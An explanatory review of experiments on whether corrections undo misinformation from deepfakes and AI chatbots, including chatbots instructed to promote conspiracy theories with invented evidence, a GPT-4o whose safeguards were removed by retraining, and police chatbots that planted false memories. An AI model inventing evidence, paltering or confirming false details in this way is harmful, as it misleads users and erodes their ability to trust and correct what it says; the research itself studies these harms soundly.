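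Many of these viewers had judged the video for themselves instead of relying on the warning. In the first experiment, 62% of those who thought it was a deepfake pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 42% mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people didn't fully trust the warning, which seemed to come from the social media platform.

Excluding people who failed an attention check, 29 in the first experiment and 49 in the second, may have made the video look more influential than it was. The check asked participants who were shown the confession where the money was hidden, so a viewer who took the warning seriously and stopped listening would have failed.

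### A fiction inside a fiction

The most important caveat in the paper is that participants may have understood the question about guilt in different ways. John Carter is a fictional character, and the video of him confessing is fake within the story too. Participants could have answered as jurors would, by disregarding the fake video. They could also have treated the confession as part of the plot, just as people who watch *Macbeth* consider Macbeth guilty even though an actor plays him. In that case, a high guilt rating would only describe what happened in the plot.

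Clark and Lewandowsky call this structure "nested fiction" and say they cannot rule out this explanation. They think it unlikely, because participants' written explanations dealt with the evidence inside the story and none expressed confusion about what was fictional. Those explanations are weak evidence, though. Clark and Lewandowsky give "He admitted that he took the money" as an example of an answer that relies on the video, but a participant retelling the plot would write the same thing.

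If all viewers had treated the confession as part of a story, the warnings would have made no difference, but they cut the average guilt rating by more than half. Many of the viewers whom the warning did not sway may still have treated it that way.

### A witness who never spoke

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a more detailed case to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky co-wrote the paper, so it extends their work and isn't an independent check on it. Its experiments were much larger, each with 1,250 people in the UK.

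All participants first read a 399-word briefing on a fictional hit-and-run. A car had badly injured a woman, a passer-by had seen a white sedan speed away, and a local politician, Christian Whittaker, had complained about the state of the road. The control group then answered the questions without watching a video. The other participants watched an AI-generated podcast clip in which a woman says she saw Whittaker at the wheel and recognised him from his posters. Before the clip, half of them read a warning, shown for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was therefore likely to be false.

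The warning raised belief that the video was a deepfake by about 1.2 standard deviations but lowered guilt scores by only about 0.76. Warned viewers still thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did. The paper's test statistics imply that roughly 60% of the video's effect remained. This is a larger share than in the John Carter experiment, but within that experiment's wide margin of error.

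Two features of the design may explain the larger share. The warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so some remaining suspicion was reasonable. The briefing also described an unsolved crime, and the fake witness identified a culprit. Spearing and colleagues suggest that discarding her testimony leaves a gap in the viewer's understanding of the event, as the model-updating account predicts. This may be why their result differs from the experiments on retracted claims about John's character, where most of the effect disappeared and there was no unsolved event to explain. The nested-fiction problem remains, however, because people used to reading stories may expect the only named politician in the briefing to be there for a reason, and the video confirms that expectation.

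### Making the witness less credible

Spearing and colleagues tested whether a warning works better when viewers also have reason to doubt the speaker. In the first experiment, they gave the AI-generated woman either a British or an Indian accent. Earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign-accented speakers less, so they expected the Indian-accented version to persuade fewer people.

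Guilt scores were about 0.2 standard deviations higher when the deepfake had an Indian accent rather than a British one, and viewers rated the Indian-accented version as more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake. The warning worked equally well with both accents. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners notice the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when it has a familiar accent. Among unwarned viewers, those who suspected a fake gave lower guilt scores when the accent was British (a correlation of −0.24), but this link was weak for the Indian accent (−0.10). With about 250 people per group, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance, and the researchers describe the support for their explanation as tentative.

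In the second experiment, a voiceover in the style of a news commentary introduced the witness either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The table shows the video's remaining effect on guilt ratings, as a percentage of its effect when viewers heard that the witness was a doctor and saw no warning. The percentages are estimates from the paper's test statistics.

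| Introduction | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Respected doctor | 100% | about 66% |
| Socialite with fraud convictions | about 58% | about 46% |

Even together, a warning and a discredited witness removed only about half of the effect. The warning removed about a fifth of the discredited witness's influence, compared with a third of the doctor's. Spearing and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They find the result somewhat reassuring, because the most damaging deepfakes are probably those of people whom viewers trust.

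The right-hand column is more revealing than the interaction because it shows that warned viewers took the accusation more seriously when it came from the doctor than when it came from the fraudster. The woman's credibility should be irrelevant if the video is fake, because she never made the accusation. Either the viewers weren't sure that the video was fake or they failed to set it aside.

Attacking a depicted person's reputation would be a poor remedy because, as Spearing and colleagues point out, it could harm real people over things they never said. They present the experiment as a way to study how warnings work. Participants also rated the voiceover as less reliable when they had seen the warning.

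### Warnings before the video and corrections after it

Both papers warned viewers before the video, so these experiments test whether people can disregard a video they have reason to think is fake as they watch it. In everyday life, people often see a clip first and learn the truth later. A later correction might work less well, because the viewer has already built the clip into her picture of the event. It might also work better, since laboratory studies of written misinformation have generally found that rebuttals work better than forewarnings. Neither paper compared a warning before the video with the same message afterwards. Viewers also answered questions within minutes, so the experiments can't show whether people forget the warning before they forget the accusation.

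In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true headlines with real photographs. Participants first rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. They then saw each headline again, marked as true or false and without its picture, and rated it again. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13.

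Before the correction, participants believed a false headline more when they found its picture realistic or thought it was strong evidence. Neither quality predicted belief after the correction, or memory for the correction a week later. Guo and colleagues conclude that corrections work about equally well whatever the picture. But their analysis held initial belief constant, so it shows only that a convincing picture doesn't make a headline harder to correct apart from raising initial belief. Headlines that participants believed more at first could still be believed more after the correction.

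The second rating isn't a strong test of continued influence either, because the instructions asked participants to judge the headlines using the information they had just received, and no question measured the headlines' influence indirectly. Even so, people who had just read that a headline was false rated it about 2 out of 10. Nobody rated the headlines without first seeing the pictures, so that score could reflect leftover belief or just how people would rate any odd headline about an animal or a natural disaster.

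### Believing a fact and disliking a person

Whether Christian Whittaker drove the car is a question of fact, and learning that the witness is fake removes a reason to believe that he did. A voter's feelings about Whittaker are not true or false in the same sense, and they can change without any change in what she believes. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) criticise research on visual disinformation for relying on how credible viewers find a video, which overlooks changes in attitude.

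*Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions* reports seven experiments by Hughes, Fried and colleagues, in which 2,558 participants watched or listened to a stranger called Chris saying very good or very bad things about himself, in genuine recordings or in deepfakes. Among people who correctly recognised a deepfake, those who got the flattering version and those who got the damning one differed in their opinion of Chris by 2.18 standard deviations, slightly below the range of 2.24 to 3.21 for deepfakes in the full samples. But these people had worked out for themselves that the recording was fake, and some may have decided so only when the researchers asked. The experiments therefore show that suspecting a deepfake does not stop it from influencing people's opinions, but leave open whether a clear correction would.

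Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested corrections of deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). The American deepfake made the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one had Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, deliver an anti-immigrant speech. Some participants then read a fact-check that refuted the statements point by point.

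Viewers found both videos much less believable than genuine speeches. The fact-check lowered belief further but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Viewers had mostly doubted the videos already, so the fact-check gave them little new information, and the harm to the politicians' reputations can't have depended much on viewers believing the videos. Opinions of the politicians fell most among their own supporters. Among Americans, watching the Pelosi video twice hurt her reputation more than watching it once, but did not make the video more believable. A media-literacy warning before the video had almost no effect.

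The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. The familiarity and retrieval accounts predict the opposite for a corrected claim. The effect looks more like a temporary dislike of a politician than a lasting false belief. In a real campaign, though, the clip would probably keep circulating.

In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos falsely implicating a politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged viewers' attitudes and emotions toward the politician and their voting intentions. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

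The results may conflict because the videos were different kinds of fake. A fake scandal accuses someone of misconduct, so its harm depends on viewers believing the misconduct happened, and a fact-check removes that belief. The fake Pelosi speech harmed her even though few viewers believed it. No experiment has compared the two kinds of video with the same fact-check, so this explanation remains a guess.

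Dan's experiment also compared AI-made videos with fakes made by traditional editing, which few other studies have done. Both did similar damage to a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not cause substantial harm, so using video seems to matter more than using AI.

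## Experiments that correct people after a chatbot has misled them

People in the deepfake experiments watched a clip and could not question it, whereas someone misled by a chatbot has usually asked it questions, and may have raised a doubt and received a reply. This could make the false belief harder to remove, but the conversation also leaves a transcript, which lets a corrector see exactly what needs correcting. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had one chatbot argue people towards conspiracy theories and a second one correct what the first had told them. On average, people ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start.

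### Talking people into a conspiracy theory and out of it

The four experiments involved 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to exchange up to ten messages with a large language model, which the researchers had randomly instructed either to promote the theory or to argue against it. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence.

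In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training. In Study 2, 814 people talked to the ordinary GPT-4o, which complied just as readily and tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot that promoted the theory then received a two-step correction. First they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they had probably been exposed to false claims. Next they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim. Participants then rated the theory a third time.

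One participant in Study 2 suspected, with an initial confidence of 49, that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied invented evidence, the rating rose to 99. It fell to 10 after the second conversation, which included the explanation that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. Average ratings also rose and then fell, but by much less.

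| Average change in belief, in points out of 100 | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the chatbot promoted the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction that followed | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| From the first rating to the last | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| In the other group, after the chatbot argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The first three rows do not add up exactly because the paper adjusts the first for people's starting belief.

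Study 4 repeated the test with 1,272 people and four of the most advanced models at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, more than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-4o delivered the correction in every case, and Costello and colleagues report that it again reversed the effect of the promotion. An older model could therefore undo the effect of newer ones, at least when it had their transcripts and instructions.

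### What a fall below the starting point means

Measured against people's starting ratings, the share of the chatbot's effect that remained after correction was negative, about −43% in Study 1 and −27% in Study 2. Starting ratings are a safer baseline here than in the hospital experiments, because earlier experiments with the same method found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

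Even when the share is negative, however, the first conversation may still have had some influence. The second chatbot gave people both a reason to disregard the first one and evidence against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so good evidence should lower the belief of someone who starts near 50, whatever she heard beforehand. Her belief could end up lower than it began but higher than it would have been without the false claims.

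People who heard only the case against the theory provide a rough check. Their belief fell by 12.1 points in Study 1 and 12.9 in Study 2, while people who heard the theory promoted and then corrected ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points lower. By this comparison, about a quarter of the promotion's effect remained in Study 1 and about two fifths in Study 2. Almost none remained in Connor Desai and Reimers's similar comparison with people who read only the correction.

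These shares are less exact than they look because the two groups heard different arguments against the theory. One chatbot tried to refute the theory as a whole, while the other had the narrower task of rebutting particular false claims about it and may have been less persuasive. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that received the corrective conversation without first being misled.

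### Why this correction did better than most

By either measure, the correction worked better than the fact-check of ChatGPT's economics article, which left more than half of the article's influence intact. Four features of the corrective conversation could explain the difference.

The correction was personal, since the second chatbot had access to the first one's claims and could respond to whatever the participant said. The writer of a fact-check for thousands of readers has to guess what each of them believes and why. But personal attention is probably not enough without facts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up to earlier work by Costello in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories when it presented counterevidence, but not when the researchers told it to persuade people without any.

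The correction also addressed the false claims one by one, and more detailed refutations of human misinformation generally work better. This can't fully explain why the correction worked, though, because only about a quarter of the claims that the chatbots made for the theories were clearly false (26.5% in Study 1 and 22.8% in Study 2). Many of the others were accurate but chosen to mislead, and rebutting only the false claims would have left them in place. Either the second chatbot went beyond the false claims on its list, or people discounted everything the first one had said once they learned how it had been working.

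That points to a third feature, the admission that the first chatbot might have made things up. In the drug experiment, a denial and a reason to distrust the source worked best together, and Costello and colleagues' correction included stronger versions of both. Disclosure alone seems to do less. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 250 people rated a manipulative chatbot's advice before and after a debriefing that revealed the manipulation. Their ratings of the advice's accuracy fell by about half a standard deviation, but their intention to rely on it fell by only about a third of a standard deviation. Another 238 people, who had used an interface that exposed the chatbot's tactics, ended lower on both measures, mainly because they had already rated the advice lower before the debriefing.

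Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments also suggest that the admission of lying was not the main reason the correction worked, since telling readers that an error was a deliberate lie was no more effective than a plain correction. But in those experiments, a character in a story told the lie. Costello and colleagues' participants learned that the chatbot had just lied to them, which may have given them a stronger reason to reconsider.

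Finally, the correction came immediately, when participants had held the stronger belief for only a few minutes and had barely used it. Immediate correction did not help Johnson and Seifert's students, but those students could still use the paint to explain what they read next. In these conversations, nothing more happened that the conspiracy theory could explain.

Everyone who was misled received the full correction, so the data cannot show how much each feature contributed. A simple extension would give one group only the admission, another only the rebuttal, and a third both. This matters in practice because the rebuttal is harder to deliver. A company can post a notice that its chatbot was wrong about something, but rebutting each false claim requires access to every affected user's conversation.

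### Ratings taken minutes after the correction

Participants sometimes guess what an experiment is about and give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Costello and colleagues think this is unlikely here. They cite research suggesting that such effects are small in online experiments. They also point to Study 4, in which participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the first conversation. The three models that promoted the theories raised belief by 16 points or more, but the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by less than nine points, which was not statistically reliable for any model. They argue that both measures should have moved if people had been trying to please the researchers.

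This argument is reasonable for the first conversation but doesn't apply to the correction. By the third rating, participants had confirmed that they had probably been exposed to false claims and had then listened to a chatbot explain which ones, so it would have been obvious which way the researchers hoped they would move the slider.

In Study 4, the people whose chatbot had argued against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. Participants were therefore not simply undoing whatever the first chatbot had told them, as they might have if they took the disclosure as an instruction to start again. They could still have been giving the socially acceptable answer, which for both groups was that the theory is false.

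The more serious gap is that nobody followed participants beyond the session. If the retrieval account is right, the false claim's influence should grow as memory of the correction fades, and a rating taken a few minutes after the correction is least likely to show this. The effects of some corrections of human-made misinformation faded when people could still encounter the same myths, and someone drawn to a conspiracy theory is likely to encounter it again.

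The researchers also ended with a direct question about how confident people were in the theory itself. Promoting one theory had raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the chatbot never mentioned. It had also raised trust in generative AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale, slightly more than arguing against the theory had. The researchers measured these side effects only before the correction. Someone who no longer thinks that aircraft spray chemicals might still trust the government a little less than before the conversation, which would be continued influence in the classic sense. The mock posts could have tested for this indirectly, but participants also wrote the second one before the correction.

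### Restricting the model to true claims

In Study 3, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues tried to prevent false claims instead of correcting them. They used the ordinary GPT-4o again but instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The chatbot promoting the theories raised belief by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2. The chatbot arguing against them was almost as persuasive as before, lowering belief by 11 points. The researchers did not preregister Study 3 and recruited its participants separately from those in Study 2, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

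Part of the improvement came from conversations in which GPT-4o was meant to promote the theory but did not argue for it. This happened in about 15% of the promoting conversations, and GPT-4o often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to lay out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in that 15%. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as in Study 2, although only 5.9% of its claims were now clearly false.

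The truthful chatbot misled people by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice called paltering. Even in Studies 1 and 2, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the rest. Correcting false claims doesn't work against paltering because there are none to correct. A correction has to supply the missing context and address the conclusion, which is harder to automate and easier to dispute.

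When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it behaved much as though it had received the same restriction. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because the models were instructed to mislead, these figures do not measure how often they mislead ordinary users by mistake. Newer versions may also behave differently.

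### Who should deliver the correction

When a chatbot makes an honest mistake, there is no second chatbot with the transcript to correct it. The correction could come from the chatbot itself, from a more authoritative source, or from a page the user happens to read. Sen and Lee compared these three in their experiment with Drew, the friendly chatbot that praised spinach as a source of iron. All three corrections stated the claim, asked for the user's reasons, countered them with evidence and invited the user to reflect.

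After the correction, participants rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise on seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew itself | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| A second chatbot, "Dr. Kerry" | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections lowered belief by similar amounts, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself, and participants' comments suggest why. Those whom Drew corrected tended to treat the mistake as made in good faith, and several took the correction as a sign of honesty. Among those who learned of the error elsewhere, one said Drew's friendliness now looked like a cover for lying.

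Sen and Lee recruited only 40 people for each group, and the statistics in the paper imply that they analysed 102 of the 120. With so few people, the difference between Drew's correction and the web page's could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.6 points in the page's favour to 1 point in Drew's. A one-point advantage would be more than a third of the average fall. The experiment shows that all three corrections lowered belief, but it can't establish much more about how they compare than that their effects were similar.

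The trust ratings have no baseline, because the experiment had no group in which the error went uncorrected and participants rated Drew only at the end. Sen and Lee conclude that outside corrections damage a chatbot's credibility and that self-correction preserves it, but the ratings would be the same if outside corrections had no effect and self-correction raised trust above its original level. Some participants did say they trusted Drew more after the correction.

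Sen and Lee also report that a stronger bond with Drew made Drew's own correction more effective. Among the people Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). In the other two groups the correlation was close to zero. Sen and Lee also report that four ratings of the relationship explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change among people whom Drew corrected. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.38, which corresponds to about 15%. The test statistics suggest that the model had no intercept. Without one, the average fall in belief counts as variation explained by the ratings, so the percentage can be high even when the ratings barely predict who changed more. The link between self-disclosure and correction is still tentative and needs testing in a larger study.

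People are right to keep trusting the chatbot Drew if it rarely makes mistakes and corrects the ones it makes. But if it makes many and corrects only a few, those corrections will lead people to believe the mistakes it leaves uncorrected. Readers who learned that a human researcher had a conflict of interest believed his later claims less, and Drew's users lose some of that protection against later false claims when it corrects itself gracefully. One participant said that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made its statements more trustworthy.

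Helping users check claims for themselves may be a better remedy. According to McVerry, access to a verification tool in Liao and Sundar's study restored some of the scepticism that a conversational chatbot had weakened.

### Memories of things that never happened

A chatbot can also change what people remember seeing. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera recording of an armed robbery in a shop. Afterward, one group answered no questions about it, and a second filled in a 25-question survey in which five questions contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that claimed to work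 for the police, and a fourth got them from a police chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm any answer that accepted a false detail, and often to elaborate on it. When a participant agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot confirmed this and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces. The chatbot could also challenge a participant who doubted a false detail. When one participant was asked about "the robber with the tattoo" and wasn't sure there had been one, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that the tattoo was easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

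A few minutes later, all four groups answered questions about the recording on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false details. They asked the same questions again a week later, and all but six people returned. The table gives the percentage of false details that people reported remembering. The last two columns show the percentage after subtracting that of the group that nobody had questioned.

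| Questioning after the video | Soon after | A week later | Excess, soon after | Excess, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 20.4 | | |
| Survey | 21.6 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot did not fade, and the rate was indeed almost the same after a week (36.8%, compared with 36.4% at first). But false memories nearly doubled over the week in the group that nobody had questioned, so the chatbot's excess over that group shrank by about a third. The rise in that group probably came from the first memory test, which asked everyone about a car and a tattoo that did not exist. Such questions can mislead people just as the survey did. After a week, the GPT-4 chatbot's excess was still about twice as large as that of the survey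 or the scripted chatbot, and people were more confident in the false memories it had given them than the unquestioned group was in its own.

The experiment compared different kinds of questioning. It provides little evidence on whether a machine is worse than a person, because no human interviewer confirmed and embellished the same false details. The confirmation probably made the difference, since the scripted chatbot, which had the same supposed authority but gave no feedback, did not reliably plant more false memories than the survey did. A police officer who praised a witness for remembering a car could do the same harm.

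Chan and colleagues suggest that agreeable AI responses could entrench false memories and make them particularly resistant to correction, but the experiment did not test a correction. The idea is plausible because a witness who thinks she saw a car may not connect that memory with the chatbot, so a warning that the chatbot invents details may not make her doubt what she remembers. As in Harman's cases of forgotten grounds, a direct denial, such as "the robbers came on foot", should work better. Showing her the recording again would probably correct the memory, but real witnesses seldom have a recording.

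Some of these answers may not have been memories. Participants had heard a police chatbot refer to its records, and could have answered yes because they assumed that the police knew. *The misinformation effect* (2026), a replication of the classic work on misleading questions, found that false suggestions reliably changed people's answers, but that demand effects accounted for part of the change. Someone who deferred to the records will stop reporting the tattoo when she hears that the records were invented, but someone who now pictures the tattoo may not.

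A later experiment shows that chatbots can create false memories with less pressure. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read either an honest AI-written summary of it or one mixed with false details, and others discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and that each group had 36 people. The group that talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false details as part of the article and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary also led to slightly more false memories than no summary, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

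People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in what they remembered, whereas the chatbot in the robbery experiment had made people more confident in its false details. The difference may come from the designs, since the police chatbot told people they were right and the other chatbot slipped its errors into a discussion. If so, false memories of the second kind should be easier to correct, because people are already unsure of them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested memory only once, immediately after the conversation, and did not attempt a correction.

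### AI dialogue as a corrector

The second chatbot in Costello and colleagues' experiments grew out of research that uses AI conversations to correct people's existing beliefs. Much of that research began with Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which reported that a short conversation cut participants' belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months, and it extended to people with deeply entrenched beliefs and to theories the conversation had not covered.

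*Science* has since attached an editorial expression of concern to that paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, problems with the public dataset made some reported values hard to reproduce, and the researchers found that the screening criteria had been applied inconsistently in the manuscript and the published analysis. The researchers say their reanalysis upholds the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. There is little doubt about the immediate effect, because belief fell by about 22% in the 2026 experiments, which used the same method. Those experiments had no follow-up, so the two-month result still depends on the 2024 paper.

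Other research also provides little evidence on how long such corrections last. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people talked with a chatbot about a financial misconception they held strongly, and the change in their belief was still detectable ten days later. People who found the chatbot more credible changed their minds more. The study presents credibility as part of how the correction works, but people may also have rated the chatbot as more credible because it had convinced them.

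Conversations with AI also seem to work on difficult subjects. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, tested them on 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes experiments in which chatbots countered emerging theories before people had become attached to them. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the effect was similar when participants thought the chatbot was a person. Spearing and colleagues had likewise found that it made little difference whether a misleading article was attributed to an AI or a person.

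The beliefs in these studies came from other people, the internet or long habit, not from the AI. The studies show that a chatbot can correct people well, but not whether an error that began with a chatbot is easier or harder for one to correct. The 2026 experiments suggest that people who trust AI more are both easier for a chatbot to correct and easier for it to mislead. Across all four, participants with more trust in AI moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent AI users moved less.

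Correcting people with AI also does not seem to teach them to spot falsehoods on their own. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-made, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they used it. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mostly because they missed more of the fakes.

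The decline may reflect growing dependence on the AI, as Rani and colleagues interpret it. But a separate test of unassisted accuracy, taken before the chat in each session, showed no significant change over the month, and those scores should also have fallen if people were losing the skill. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, and people judged only four new items alone in each session, so fatigue or a harder set of pictures could have produced part of the decline. It is safer to conclude that people did not improve, since neither test showed any gain after a month of practice with an assistant that was nearly always right. The researchers had ensured this accuracy beforehand by removing the six of 55 items that the assistant misjudged.

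## Experiments on AI errors that people repeat without the AI

Rani and colleagues' participants practised with an assistant that was nearly always right. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people an assistant that kept repeating one mistake, then took it away. Some people kept making the mistake without it. Nobody had told them which suggestions were wrong, so this is the persistence of an uncorrected error rather than continued influence in the strict sense.

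### One rule and one repeated mistake

In a simulated diagnosis task, participants looked at pictures of tissue, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. For half of them, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive and one with more light cells was negative. The other half used the reverse rule. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded the few who could not apply the rule after two attempts.

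Some participants then saw a label above each picture, presented as the verdict of a diagnostic AI. The AI did not exist, and the researchers had set the labels themselves. In the first experiment, the labels were right for 50 of 60 samples and wrong for all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. The 85 psychology students who saw the labels misjudged an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, and the 84 who did not see them misjudged 0.7.

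The next two experiments used participants recruited online and added a phase without the AI. In the second, 100 people judged 60 samples with the labels and then 25 without them, while 99 people worked alone throughout. In the third, 98 people had the AI for their first 40 samples and worked alone on the next 40, and 99 people did the two phases in the opposite order. The table shows how often each group misjudged the samples that the AI always got wrong.

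| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Errors on the other samples were rare in every group, so the rule was easy and the labels caused the errors. In the second experiment, the labels raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while they were on the screen and by 13 points, about 45% of that increase, after they were removed. In the third, about 87% of the increase remained, measured against the people who had not yet seen the AI. Both percentages measure how much of the effect remains when people simply stop getting the advice, not how much remains after a correction. They also differ too much for either to be a good estimate of how much carry-over to expect elsewhere.

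All of this happened in one sitting, with the unassisted samples straight after the assisted ones, so the habit might not have lasted until the next day. The paper nevertheless describes an influence on behaviour "in the long term".

### A slow return to attention, or a new rule

Vicente and Matute suggest that people who had relied on the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned the AI's way of sorting samples and kept using it. The third experiment favours the second explanation. If people had been gradually recovering their attention, their errors should have declined over the 40 unassisted samples, but they did not.

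The AI's mistake also had a simple structure. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), discussing a later study of the same kind, points out that such an error amounts to a shifted threshold. Under the correct rule, a sample was positive if more than half its cells were dark. The AI's labels fitted a rule with a threshold somewhere between 30% and 40%. Someone who had learned this rule would also call an evenly split sample positive, although the AI had never labelled one.

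To test whether people had learned a new rule from the AI, the researchers included five evenly split samples in the unassisted phases. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI sorted these samples in the direction of its error 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who had always worked alone. In the third experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%. Most participants probably never adopted the new rule, though. In the unassisted phase of the second experiment, error rates averaged 18% with a standard deviation of 31 points, which means that a minority made many errors while most people made few.

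The later study used 86 medical students and an AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one difficult type. After the AI was gone, the students who had used it repeated its error and extended it to new cases, but its guidance still helped them on the types of case where it had been correct. Telling them to forget everything the AI taught them would therefore be a poor correction, since it would discard the useful part too.

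Other experiments have measured the same learning by asking people for their judgement before showing them each piece of advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy in each of 300 trials, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Their initial answers also became more biased with exposure to the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), people who got advice from an unbalanced diagnostic AI gave steadily higher estimates of dengue even before they saw its advice on a case, while people who got balanced advice did not.

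### People who noticed the errors

Participants in the tissue experiments could have corrected the AI themselves, because they could see the cells and knew the rule. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had used the AI said afterwards that they had detected errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of all participants did. The paper doesn't report whether these people repeated fewer errors than the rest, so we can't tell how much noticing helped. The averages show only that errors can be widely noticed and still often repeated in the same group.

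Effort is one reason people follow advice they could see is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation work with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Counting cells, though not hard, takes more effort than reading a coloured label.

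To test continued influence itself, the researchers would have had to tell people, after the assisted phase, that the AI had been wrong about every sample with 40% dark cells. The unassisted phase would then have shown how much of the error remained after the correction. If Harman is right that people forget the grounds for their beliefs, telling them "these samples are negative" would reduce the error more than telling them "the AI was unreliable".

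### Warnings before the AI is switched on

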